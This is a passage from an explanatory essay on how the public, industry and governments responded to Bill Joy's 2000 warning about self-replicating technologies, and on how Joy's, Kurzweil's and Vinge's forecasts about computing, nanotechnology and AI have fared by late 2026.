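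This plan begins as Nixon did, with one country stopping first, and it faces the same danger of secret cheating. The stakes are higher because a country that cheated on AI might gain a decisive lead, which the Soviet Union did not get from its biological weapons. But the most advanced AI has so far been easier to police than Joy expected. He thought intelligent machines, like the other GNR technologies, would need no rare materials or large facilities, but companies train the leading models in enormous data centers full of chips that few manufacturers can make. Anthropic's policy chief has called for blocking the sale of the best chips to China. Inspectors could count the chips and watch the data centers, much as the agency proposed in 1946 would have guarded uranium. Inspection would become harder if researchers learned to build equally capable models with far less computing power.

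## How did the public, the technology industry and governments respond?

The Washington Post covered Joy's essay on Sunday, March 12, 2000, before *Wired* reached the newsstands. In *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, Garreau (2000) reported that Joy feared "something like extinction" within two generations. Over the following months, many people praised Joy for speaking out, but far fewer supported giving up any technology. The US government raised its spending on nanotechnology every year and began to fund studies of how the field might affect society.

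### A warning from an insider

Reporters considered the warning newsworthy mainly because Joy had written it. Garreau called the prediction striking because Joy had invented much of the technology he was criticizing. Stewart Brand, whom Garreau described as an Internet pioneer, called Joy "the adult in the room". In The New York Times the next day, Markoff (2000) pointed out that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

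The timing added to the surprise. The Nasdaq, a stock index full of technology companies, had peaked on March 10, and Joy had written a generally optimistic cover article, "Digital Wonders", for the March 6 issue of Fortune. He told Markoff that the article was about short-term issues in the computer industry, while the essay was about long-term forces that would be harder to control.

Joy also told Garreau that he wanted his warning to recall the letter Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt in 1939 about the possibility of an atomic bomb. On the television program *Good Morning America*, Charles Gibson then told viewers that the essay was "being compared" to Einstein's letter, without mentioning that Joy had made the comparison himself. Some later accounts credit the comparison to the Times of London. It does not fit Joy's argument well, because Einstein urged Roosevelt to secure a supply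 of uranium and speed up American research, and his letter helped to start the work that Joy thought the physicists should have stopped.

In his interview with Markoff, Joy said he doubted that anyone could rein in these technologies in the commercial world, even though his own proposal depended on companies holding back. Asked whether a technological species could expect to survive, he answered, "yes, but not without additional care".

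Other technologists were less worried. Nathan Myhrvold, who was on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, usually because the next generation seemed "really different and really scary". That history is a good reason to distrust a general fear of novelty, but Myhrvold's quoted remarks do not address Joy's specific reason for thinking these technologies were different, which was their ability to copy themselves. Danny Hillis, who had tried to reassure Joy over dinner, told Markoff that very few technologists looked at the whole picture, and that most who did were optimists.

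The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) found mixed opinions at PC Forum, an industry conference in Arizona. Michael Campbell of the software company SAP America said that technology was changing the world "dramatically for the better". Steve Kirsch, who had founded the search company Infoseek, thought some research, such as that on embryonic stem cells, was moving too slowly. Steve Larsen of Net Perceptions, which made software for personalizing websites, said Joy was "right on the mark" that technologists failed to study the long-range effects of their work. Agreeing with this criticism did not necessarily mean supporting a ban.

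### The Stanford symposium

On April 1, less than three weeks after the first reports, Joy and Kurzweil took part in the Stanford symposium at which Moravec forecast his generations of robots. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organized the event. Its subject came from books Kurzweil and Moravec had published in 1999. In a description of the symposium, reprinted in Foresight's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, the question was whether their forecast that machines would outstrip people "intellectually and spiritually" was reasonable fact or complete fiction.

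The other speakers were Kevin Kelly; Ralph Merkle; Frank Drake, an astronomer who searched for signals from other civilizations; and John Holland and John Koza, who developed programs by a process modeled on natural selection. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, forwarded the announcement to colleagues three days before the event. *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (Engelbart, 2000) asked whether people would become "collectively capable enough, soon enough" to deal with such problems.

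The fullest account is a report on the Ceptual Institute's website by a man who attended. He put the audience at 700 to 800. He wrote that Hofstadter admitted stacking the panel to avoid another debate about whether a machine could be conscious, so philosophers like John Searle, who would have rejected the premise, were absent. Holland thought that artificial intelligence was still waiting for a breakthrough, but nobody argued that thinking machines were impossible. That left Joy as the main speaker for giving technology up, in front of people who mostly expected it to succeed.

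Joy told the audience that machines might process vast amounts of information without any values to guide them. Another listener's notes suggest that he spent much of his time on engineered diseases and put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent. That range is compatible with the "better than even" odds of survival that Joy had attributed to Kurzweil.

Moravec replied directly to Joy, arguing that dynamite also reproduces itself in a sense, because people pass on the knowledge of how to make it. He said society had evolved ways of dealing with bombers, much as animals evolved immune systems, and that if someone created a new disease, a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it. He also said that nanotechnology could "cancel out" biotechnology and that robotics could evade both, since people without biological bodies would not catch diseases. This last argument probably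 would not have reassured Joy, who feared that people who became machines would no longer be human.

Moravec also used one of Joy's premises to argue against him. Because the new technologies needed no special materials and people could develop them on a small scale, he put the possibility of stopping them at "essentially zero". He argued that companies would keep improving them, since even a slightly better process lets one company grow at another's expense, and recalled a slogan from American industry in the 1980s, "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate." Joy thought limits were necessary because small groups would be able to do this work, but Moravec thought the same fact made limits impossible. Both could be right, which would make the outlook worse than either man's conclusion suggests.

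Merkle and Joy argued several times. Merkle said that researchers had to develop nanotechnology quickly, because otherwise someone with different values might do it first. Joy asked him, "Is nanotechnology mainly offensive or defensive?" According to the Ceptual Institute's report, Merkle avoided the question. The question mattered because developing nanotechnology first protects a country only if the technology is more useful for defense than for attack. If it is more useful for attack, a country that develops it second can still do terrible damage.

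Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read a mock press release in which Joy announced that he was stopping all work on software and hardware because it might harm the world. The audience laughed. About half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that pursuing every line of research without restraint was probably naive, and that some caution was wise. The Ceptual Institute's report is the only source for the size of the audience, Joy's question to Merkle, the press release and the concession. Its author sympathized with Joy and may have read more into the concession than Kurzweil meant, since Kurzweil had already discussed the dangers in his book.

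Other listeners' accounts partly support this picture. One listener wrote in *Re: Event on April 1*, a post to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts, that Joy had done "an admirable job" in front of a hostile audience and might have persuaded more people if he had published this talk instead of the essay. But the same listener thought Merkle had done far better. Another agreed with Merkle but complained that he had answered Joy mostly with jokes. Joy also had supporters in the room, and after the symposium people crowded around him in the hallway for most of an hour.

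### What the readers of *Wired* wrote

*Wired* printed readers' letters about the essay in its July issue. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), another mailing-list post, counted 85 readers over about ten pages. The writer had expected them to "rake Joy over the coals" and was disappointed that most were generally favorable. The count and judgment are one reader's, and they cover only the letters that *Wired* chose to print. The magazine introduced the letters by calling the debate "one of the most essential conversations of this new century" and said that members of Congress and President Clinton's inner circle had joined in, though it had reason to show that its cover story mattered.

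Many of the favorable letters praised Joy for raising the subject but did not discuss his proposals. Alex Vella, an engineer, called the essay "Nobel Prize thinking" and wanted universities to make it required reading. Doug Ellis, a communications director, felt more inspired than afraid. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling was pleased that a famous programmer had come forward with a moral crisis and a personal confession, and wrote, "Clearly you should always have the moral crisis *first*." Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer books, wished that Joy's words would move political leaders.

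Scott McNealy, the head of Sun, had founded the company with Joy. He responded with a friendly letter that didn't commit Sun to any action. In it, he praised Joy's record of "predicting and inventing the future" and suggested that "maybe we all need to spend more time thinking" about the issues.

Some readers disagreed with Joy outright. Gregory Stock doubted that people would give up advanced technology, and George Dyson denied that machines were replacing people. Others accepted some form of relinquishment and discussed how much would be wise. In his letter, Kurzweil supported fine-grained relinquishment, but only to gain "more time to develop the necessary defensive technologies". He wrote that it would not solve the problem by itself.

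In a letter, Vernor Vinge said he liked Kurzweil's approach but was suspicious of any relinquishment that would "require nonrelinquished enforcement". If governments banned nanotechnology and the police could find violators only with microscopic sensors, the police would have to develop the forbidden technology, and everyone else would have to trust them with it. This objection applies more strongly to a ban on surveillance technology or advanced AI than to a ban on a particular disease, because inspectors can search a laboratory without having the disease themselves. The letter is milder than Vinge's other writing on the subject, which treats bans on research as futile.

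The writer who counted the letters feared that "relinquishment" would become a buzzword, and that groups from Greenpeace to the conservative Christian Moral Majority would each demand bans on whatever they disliked. Joy's vagueness had left him open to this criticism.

Critics outside *Wired* had a much lower opinion of Joy's proposal. In June, excerpts from a critique circulated on the same mailing list under the heading *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000). According to the critique, technical people found the bans Joy proposed "somewhere between frightening and laughable". Defenders of civil liberties had been worried since March because they expected people to listen to him. Trei (2000) warned in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research* that Joy had "reputation capital to burn".

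### Virginia Postrel's attack

Virginia Postrel, editor-at-large of the libertarian magazine Reason, wrote one of the harshest replies, *Joy, to the World*, published there in June 2000. She accepted that self-replicating technologies "can be genuinely scary" but called Joy's remedy naive and totalitarian. Inspectors, she argued, would have to watch every garage, basement and mountain hideaway on Earth. She also argued that people in China and India would develop nanotechnology just for the material plenty it promised, and that rich eccentrics would pay for biotechnology to save the people they loved.

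Postrel's most original criticism was of Joy's claim that if people could agree "as a species" on what they wanted and where they were headed, they might understand what to relinquish. She replied that six billion people with their own purposes would never agree on this, so by Joy's own reasoning they could not know what to give up. She thought he imagined a small elite settling everyone's future.

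Postrel was right that people cannot agree on where humanity should go, but they can ban something without such an agreement. The governments that signed the biological and chemical weapons treaties had very different ideas about humanity's future, and they needed to agree only that they would be safer without the weapons. Her objection therefore weakens Joy's hope for a shared plan more than it weakens the case for particular bans.

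Postrel wanted people to respond to disagreement by developing as much knowledge as possible, so that they would have many ways to recover from a disaster. She pointed out that when the United States gave up biological weapons, it kept its public health agency and continued vaccinating its soldiers. She also listed questions that a serious study would have asked, such as whether engineers could make nanomachines depend on an outside source of energy. Her advice is sound for any disaster that leaves enough people to recover, but Joy worried most about one that would leave too few.

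She cited Iraq as proof that states could hide weapons from inspectors, telling him to spend some time in Baghdad. Iraq had indeed concealed a biological weapons program from the United Nations until 1995. But after the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s, under pressure from inspections and sanctions. The inspectors had helped disarm Iraq without knowing it.

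Postrel also suspected Joy's motives. She read the essay as an attack on commerce and the open society, "just wrapped in cool clothes". In *Postrel responds to Bill Joy*, the Foresight Institute praised her article and complained that she would not get a tenth of the coverage Joy had received.

Joy found audiences outside the computer industry. In August 2000 he told readers of the French newspaper Libération, in *Gare aux robots cinglés* (Joy, 2000), that he had recently spoken at a conference on future technologies sponsored by the US Defense Department. *Re: Bill Joy again* describes a forum on science and religion that took his essay as its starting point and whose sponsors included Grace Cathedral in San Francisco and a program of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Yet in April 2001 Joy complained that the high-tech world had barely responded. He had received many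 replies, including those of Michael Dertouzos, Jaron Lanier, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, but most of them argued that he was wrong, and he had been asking scientists and companies to change what they worked on.

### Did the essay change nanotechnology policy?

Joy warned that nanotechnology could help to end the human species just as the United States was expanding its research in the field. Federal agencies had been planning a joint program since 1998, and President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, two months before Joy's essay appeared. The initiative promised "unprecedented control over the material world" in its promotional brochure.

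In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) traced what happened next by counting how often popular publications in a large news database mentioned nanotechnology. The table shows their count alongside the federal funding figures from Fisher and Mahajan's *Contradictory intent?* (2006).

| Year | Press mentions of nanotechnology | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 183 | $255 million |
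| 2000 | 423 | $270 million |
| 2003 | more than 1,750 | $770 million |

Bennett and Sarewitz thought Joy's essay might have done as much as the new initiative to attract this attention. Joy's standing made him hard to dismiss, and the contrast between his forecast and the brochure's made a good story. Yearly totals cannot separate the effects of the essay and the initiative, because both date from early 2000. The funding figures show more clearly that the essay did not slow funding for nanotechnology.

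In September 2000 the National Science Foundation, the government agency that pays for much of the country's basic research, held a two-day workshop on the social effects of nanotechnology. Bennett and Sarewitz traced the workshop to two influences other than Joy's essay. The government was copying the Human Genome Project, which had paid for research on ethics and law for a decade. It was also following a 1999 recommendation from the president's committee on information technology to study the social and economic effects of computing. Joy had co-chaired that committee, so he may have influenced the policy slightly before he published the essay.

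The essay influenced what people discussed at the workshop. In *Nanotechnology and unintended consequences* (2001), a paper for the published volume, the historian Edward Tenner wrote that new technology had always inspired both utopias and visions of catastrophe. He thought "the note of alarm among the leaders of change" was new, and named Drexler and Joy. Sarewitz, who attended, remembered the event as "ill-focused". According to the volume, studying social effects would help the initiative succeed sooner and let people make "necessary course corrections". Over the next four years the foundation spent about $10 million on such studies, compared with about $750 million on nanotechnology as a whole. That share, a little over 1 percent, was enough to support some scholars but unlikely to change the direction of the field.

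Many nanotechnology scientists responded to Joy by denying that self-replicating machines were possible. Bennett and Sarewitz speculated that the scientists had to insist on this because machines that could escape control would create a strong case for stopping some research, which they found unthinkable. This may explain why the scientists argued so energetically, but it does not show that they were wrong. Their campaign largely kept self-replication out of mainstream discussions of nanotechnology's social effects.

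It may also have affected the research that Drexler's supporters wanted. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* reported that the federal government had spent nothing on advanced molecular machines by late 2006, when the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended experiments. The government had thus spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology without funding the branch that most alarmed Joy. Leading scientists had told officials that the machines would not work. The result resembled fine-grained relinquishment, but officials had not chosen it for safety.

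### The law of 2003 and the British inquiry

Kurzweil addressed lawmakers directly in April 2003, when he testified at a House Science Committee hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. He said nanotechnology and related technologies would help people overcome "pollution, poverty, disease, and aging". Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, warned the committee that failing to develop nanotechnology would "amount to unilateral disarmament". The political theorist Langdon Winner recommended asking panels of ordinary citizens to examine plans for nanotechnology.

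President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act on December 3, 2003. Fisher and Mahajan saw a tension between two of its policies. The law required agencies to move quickly, out of fear that the United States would fall behind other countries, and to let social concerns influence the research while it was under way. Fisher and Mahajan thought the second requirement could be a radical change, since governments had usually considered such concerns after engineers had finished their work.

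The law lists the development of AI beyond human capacity among these concerns. It also ordered a study of whether the country needed standards for self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies. These topics closely resemble the safeguards that Kurzweil and the Foresight Institute had been recommending. The law calls for panels of citizens, as Winner had suggested, but does not call for anyone to give up a line of research.

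Fisher and Mahajan treat Joy as one of several sources of pressure. Michael Crichton's best-selling novel *Prey* (2002) had described a nanotechnological disaster, and Greenpeace and the ETC Group, an activist organization, had published critical reports in 2003. Officials also remembered how public opposition had hurt nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Phillip Bond, a senior official at the Commerce Department, said six days after the signing that the government had to address ethical issues early "as a business proposition".

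The clause on AI is the best evidence that the debate between Joy and Kurzweil influenced the law. Neither ETC Group's main concerns, which were health, the environment and who would benefit, nor fear of a consumer boycott explains an interest in superhuman machines. But the clause could have come from either man's side of the debate, or from someone else who had read the same books. Joy may plausibly have influenced it, but the witnesses' influence on the law as a whole is easier to see.

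In April 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, probably because of ETC Group's work, and revived the phrase "gray goo", which Joy had helped to make famous. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. In their report of July 2004, the two academies found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They concentrated on tiny manufactured particles, a hazard Joy had hardly discussed. Companies were already putting these particles into products, and the academies recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals.

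The public had paid less attention than the officials feared. In early 2004 the political scientists Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie surveyed 1,536 Americans and found that most knew little about nanotechnology and were more hopeful than worried. The risk they most wanted to avoid was losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices. A majority shared some of Joy's distrust of industry and had little confidence that business leaders would protect them.

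### Joy after Sun

Joy left Sun in September 2003. He said he was ready for different challenges and did not cite moral grounds for leaving, as he had once imagined he might. In January 2005 he became a partner at Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that had backed Sun, Amazon and Google.

In February 2006, four months after Joy and Kurzweil had called for a crash program against new viruses, Joy's venture capital firm, Kleiner Perkins, set up a $200 million fund for defenses against pandemics and biological attacks. Joy helped lead the fund, which looked for companies developing vaccines, drugs and better ways to detect outbreaks. In a talk at the TED conference that month, he suggested that businesses doing dangerous work should have to insure against a catastrophe, so that their costs would reflect the risk. This might discourage companies from doing such work, but it would not deter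 terrorists.

The fund was tiny compared with the program that Joy and Kurzweil had requested. It also depended on investors who expected a profit, although the market for a pandemic vaccine is uncertain until a pandemic begins. Joy put much of his later effort into clean energy and new materials, including a solid plastic that could replace the flammable liquid in batteries.

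## How have the predictions fared by the end of 2026?

Machine intelligence is arriving close to the dates Kurzweil and Joy gave for it, but the nanotechnology they both expected has not arrived. Kurzweil's 1999 book made well over two hundred smaller predictions for 2009 and 2019, and most did not come true on time. The table quotes a selection of forecasts. "Open" means the due date has not passed.

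| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | State in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 2023 | AI outdoes people at many tasks, but not at all of them | Late |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | 2005–2030 | Four years remain | Open |
| Joy, 2000 | Molecular electronics to become "enormously lucrative within this decade" | about 2010 | Computer chips are still silicon | Wrong |
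| Joy, 2000 | "The enabling breakthrough to assemblers seems quite likely within the next 20 years" | about 2020 | Nobody has built an assembler | Wrong |
| Joy, 2000 | Machines "a million times as powerful as the personal computers of today" | 2030 | True of large data-center machines, not of PCs | Partly right |
| Joy, 2000 | An intelligent robot "possible by 2030" | 2030 | The software is far ahead of the bodies | Open |
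| Kurzweil, 2000 | Nanotechnological self-replicators "probably more than two decades" away | after 2020 | None exist | Right so far |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | "Unused computes on the Internet are being harvested" | 2009 | Volunteers were lending their computers to science projects by then | Right |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" | 2009 | Engineers put the intelligence into cars instead | Wrong |
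| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $1,000 computer "approximately equal to the computational ability of the human brain" | 2019 | True only on a low estimate of the brain | Late at best |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | "Three-dimensional nanotube lattices are now a prevalent form of computing circuitry" | 2019 | Nanotube chips remain experimental | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | "People are beginning to have relationships with automated personalities" | 2019 | Companion chatbots had users by 2019 and are now common | Right |
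| Kurzweil, 2002 | A computer will pass a strict Turing test | 2029 | AI has passed short versions | Open |

### Did computers become a million times as powerful?

Joy did not say how to measure a computer's power or what his million-fold machines would cost, so the answer depends on the comparison. One of the fastest home computers of 2000 had a 1 GHz Pentium III processor and cost about $3,000. It could do at most 4 billion calculations per second with 32-bit numbers, a format common in games and scientific software. A similar buyer in 2026 might choose a PC with an RTX 5090, a graphics card that Nvidia released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. The whole computer would cost at least $4,000 and could do about 105 trillion such calculations per second:

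105 trillion ÷ 4 billion ≈ 26,000

The next table adds two comparisons that favor Joy. All the speeds are theoretical peaks, which ordinary programs rarely reach.

| Machine | Approximate price | Number format | Calculations per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC of 2000 | $3,000 | 32-bit | 4 billion | 1 |
| PC with an RTX 5090 | $4,000 or more | 32-bit | 105 trillion | 26,000 |
| The same PC | $4,000 or more | 4-bit | 1,700 trillion | 420,000 |
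| Nvidia data-center rack with 72 graphics processors | $3 million | 32-bit | 5,800 trillion | 1.4 million |

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, which is too few for most science, but many neural networks work almost as well with 4-bit numbers after training. The third row still exaggerates the gain, because the Pentium III could also work faster using numbers with fewer bits.

The last row already exceeds the millionfold gain that Joy forecast for 2030. He expected companies to build such machines "in quantity", which they do, and he did not say they would sell for the price of a PC. But he was comparing them with personal computers, and a reader in 2000 would probably have imagined a desktop machine. Desktop computing power has doubled about every 21 months since 2000, and at that pace the gain in 2030 will be about 125,000, an eighth of what he forecast. Kurzweil's yearly doubling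 would have produced a gain of 67 million by 2026, about 2,500 times the actual gain.

Slower-than-expected progress in computing also delayed the $1,000 computer that Kurzweil predicted would match the human brain. The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) raised the price limit to $6,000 and still found nothing close to the 20 million billion calculations per second he had specified. A version of Apple's iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 managed 11 trillion, about 1/1,800 of that speed.

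After inflation, $1,000 in 1999 is worth roughly $2,000 in 2026, the list price of the RTX 5090 graphics card alone. In 32-bit calculations, the card is about 190 times too slow to match Kurzweil's original estimate of the brain's speed, but it matches the estimate of 10¹⁴ calculations per second in his 2005 book. The prediction was therefore either about five years late or is still far from coming true, and neuroscientists cannot yet say which estimate is better. His forecast that the same money will buy the capacity of 1,000 brains in 2029 looks hopeless on the original estimate, because the card's successors would have to become 190,000 times faster in three years.

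Joy was roughly right about the growth of computing, but he wrongly expected it to come from molecular electronics. That field seemed to be succeeding in December 2001, when the journal *Science* named molecular circuits its breakthrough of the year. Less than a year later, investigators at Bell Labs found that Jan Hendrik Schön, a leading researcher in the field, had fabricated data. Chipmakers kept improving silicon instead, using light of shorter wavelengths to shrink transistors and putting thousands of small processors on one chip. Joy had also expected profits from molecular electronics to pay for work on assemblers, but those profits did not appear, and assemblers had no other way to advance.

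Vinge had described a different future, in which hardware leveled off in the early 2000s and no mind ever "woke up". One measure, processor clock speed, did stop rising quickly around 2005, because faster chips ran too hot. Vinge had expected the chips to become too complex to design. Engineers turned to doing more calculations at once, which happens to suit neural networks very well.

### Who is right about Kurzweil's record?

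Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized the best-known independent scoring of Kurzweil's 1999 book. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated the statements on a five-point scale from true to false, though only one rated all of them. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, rated them separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers gave 3,078 ratings.

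| Scoring | Statements | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil on 2009 | 147 | 86% | – | – |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers on 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers on 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers on 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions as correct. Twelve of those were "essentially correct", by which he meant they would come true within a year or two. In another count, he gave himself 102 out of 108, or 94 percent.

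Some of the gap comes from how each side divided the text. A reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that Kurzweil's predictions often come in groups, where the later ones depend on the first, and suspected that Kurzweil had counted each success separately but each failed group as a single mistake. Suppose Kurzweil made ten groups of four linked predictions and got five groups entirely right and the other five entirely wrong. Counting every prediction gives him 20 out of 40, or 50 percent. Counting each failed group as one mistake gives him 20 successes and 5 failures, or 80 percent.

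Kurzweil and the volunteers also interpreted the wording of the predictions differently. Another reader noticed that Kurzweil seemed to call a product "common" if anyone could buy it, even if it was expensive and few people owned one. Volunteers who had never seen the product would mark the same prediction false. They might also not have heard of the newest devices, while Kurzweil, who worked among inventors, may have overestimated how widely they were used.

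The volunteers' scores also call for some caution, since the two groups differed by 12 percentage points over the same book. Even the more generous group gave Kurzweil less than half the score he gave himself. The outside ratings are the better guide because Kurzweil was judging his own work. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used the book as one of five case studies and found that AI experts were generally overconfident.

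It is harder to say what counts as a good score. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was much better than chance for predictions this specific, but he had no way to calculate what chance would produce. Some predictions were also much easier than others. One volunteer marked "Intelligent roads are in use" false and the next sentence, that local roads were still mostly conventional, true, so Kurzweil got half credit for the pair even though its only surprising part was wrong. A fairer test would compare his score with the scores of other people who had predicted the same things in advance.

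All the volunteers who rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 agreed that five were false, and most of those were about virtual reality, including one of a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. They gave their highest marks to his forecasts that society would still have an underclass and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption. His predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely came true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person.

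Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware or biology. By 2020, as one of Armstrong's readers observed, ordinary people could use automatic translation in conversation and read live captions of speech, though these had become good only in the previous few years. Most of his forecasts for 2019 should be true by 2029 if they run ten years late, or by 2039 if change takes twice as long as he expects. Neither delay would make the forecast of nanotube chips come true, because engineers met that need in another way.

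### What could AI do by late 2026?

AI has advanced fastest in work whose results a computer can check, most clearly in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours (*"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

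Progress in software has been steadier and easier to measure. The evaluator METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model succeeds only half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI gives these results:

| Model | Released | Time a person needs for the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, in the first ChatGPT | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
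| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The length of the tasks grew 1,440-fold in 39 months, doubling about every 3.7 months. A forecast based on Kurzweil's six-year doubling time for programmers' productivity would have greatly underestimated this growth.

Models do much worse where nobody can check an answer automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its tests in November. One task was to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.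 Companies train models in coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but they have no similarly quick way to tell whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

Vinge's forecast is still open because of this unevenness. An AI that solves a famous problem in 88 hours is superhuman at that kind of work, but Vinge meant a mind greater than the human one, and that includes judgment. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) said he still thought his schedule was right. He died in March 2024, with almost seven years of that schedule left.

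### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Vinge's argument depended on each intelligent machine helping to build a better one sooner. METR has come closest to measuring this feedback. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

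METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period, which would make its acceleration look larger than the industry's.

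Faster progress alone would not confirm Vinge's feedback, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put AI's own contribution at a factor of 1.7, which fits treating the 80 percent as a share of the doubling:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

METR said it would not be surprised if the total acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The same formula then puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. That range runs from AI being a useful research tool to AI already adding more to progress than everything else that changed in that time.

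Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that it had no decisive evidence of AI's role, and that AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training work on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives more weight to METR's finding that it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the runaway process that Vinge described.

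Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts sharply after reading the assessment. They now think AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Either result would come within Vinge's window, and the second would settle his forecast. But less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the current pace had a chance of less than 4 percent. Because one report moved their forecasts this much, another could move them back.

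### Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil has a charity bet on his most famous date, 2029. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by then, and Kurzweil took the other side. The stakes are $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The Long Now Foundation, which Danny Hillis helped to start, administers the bet.

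Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a way to judge whether a machine can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing left many details open, so Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published a detailed procedure:

1. A committee chooses three judges and three people to compete with the computer. Each man or his representative has one seat on the committee, and a neutral member has the third.
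2. Each judge chats with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
3. The judges decide whether each candidate is human and rank all four from least to most human.
4. The computer passes if at least two judges take it for a human and its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the people.

AI has already passed an easier version of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. When they told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. GPT-4o, without the persona, was chosen only 21 percent of the time, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. So the instructions mattered at least as much as the model.

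The interviews in Kurzweil's bet are 24 times as long as those in Jones and Bergen's experiment, and a careful judge can use the time to look for contradictions. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, and only one of their participants mistook the machine for a person. They concluded that claims that AI had passed the test were premature. But they tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so their result is better evidence of the test's difficulty than of what AI could do in December 2026.

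Kurzweil has not claimed victory early. In 2014 the organizers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil was unimpressed, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. The bet is still open, and forecasters favor him. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, stood at 85 percent in September 2025, with 524 contributors.

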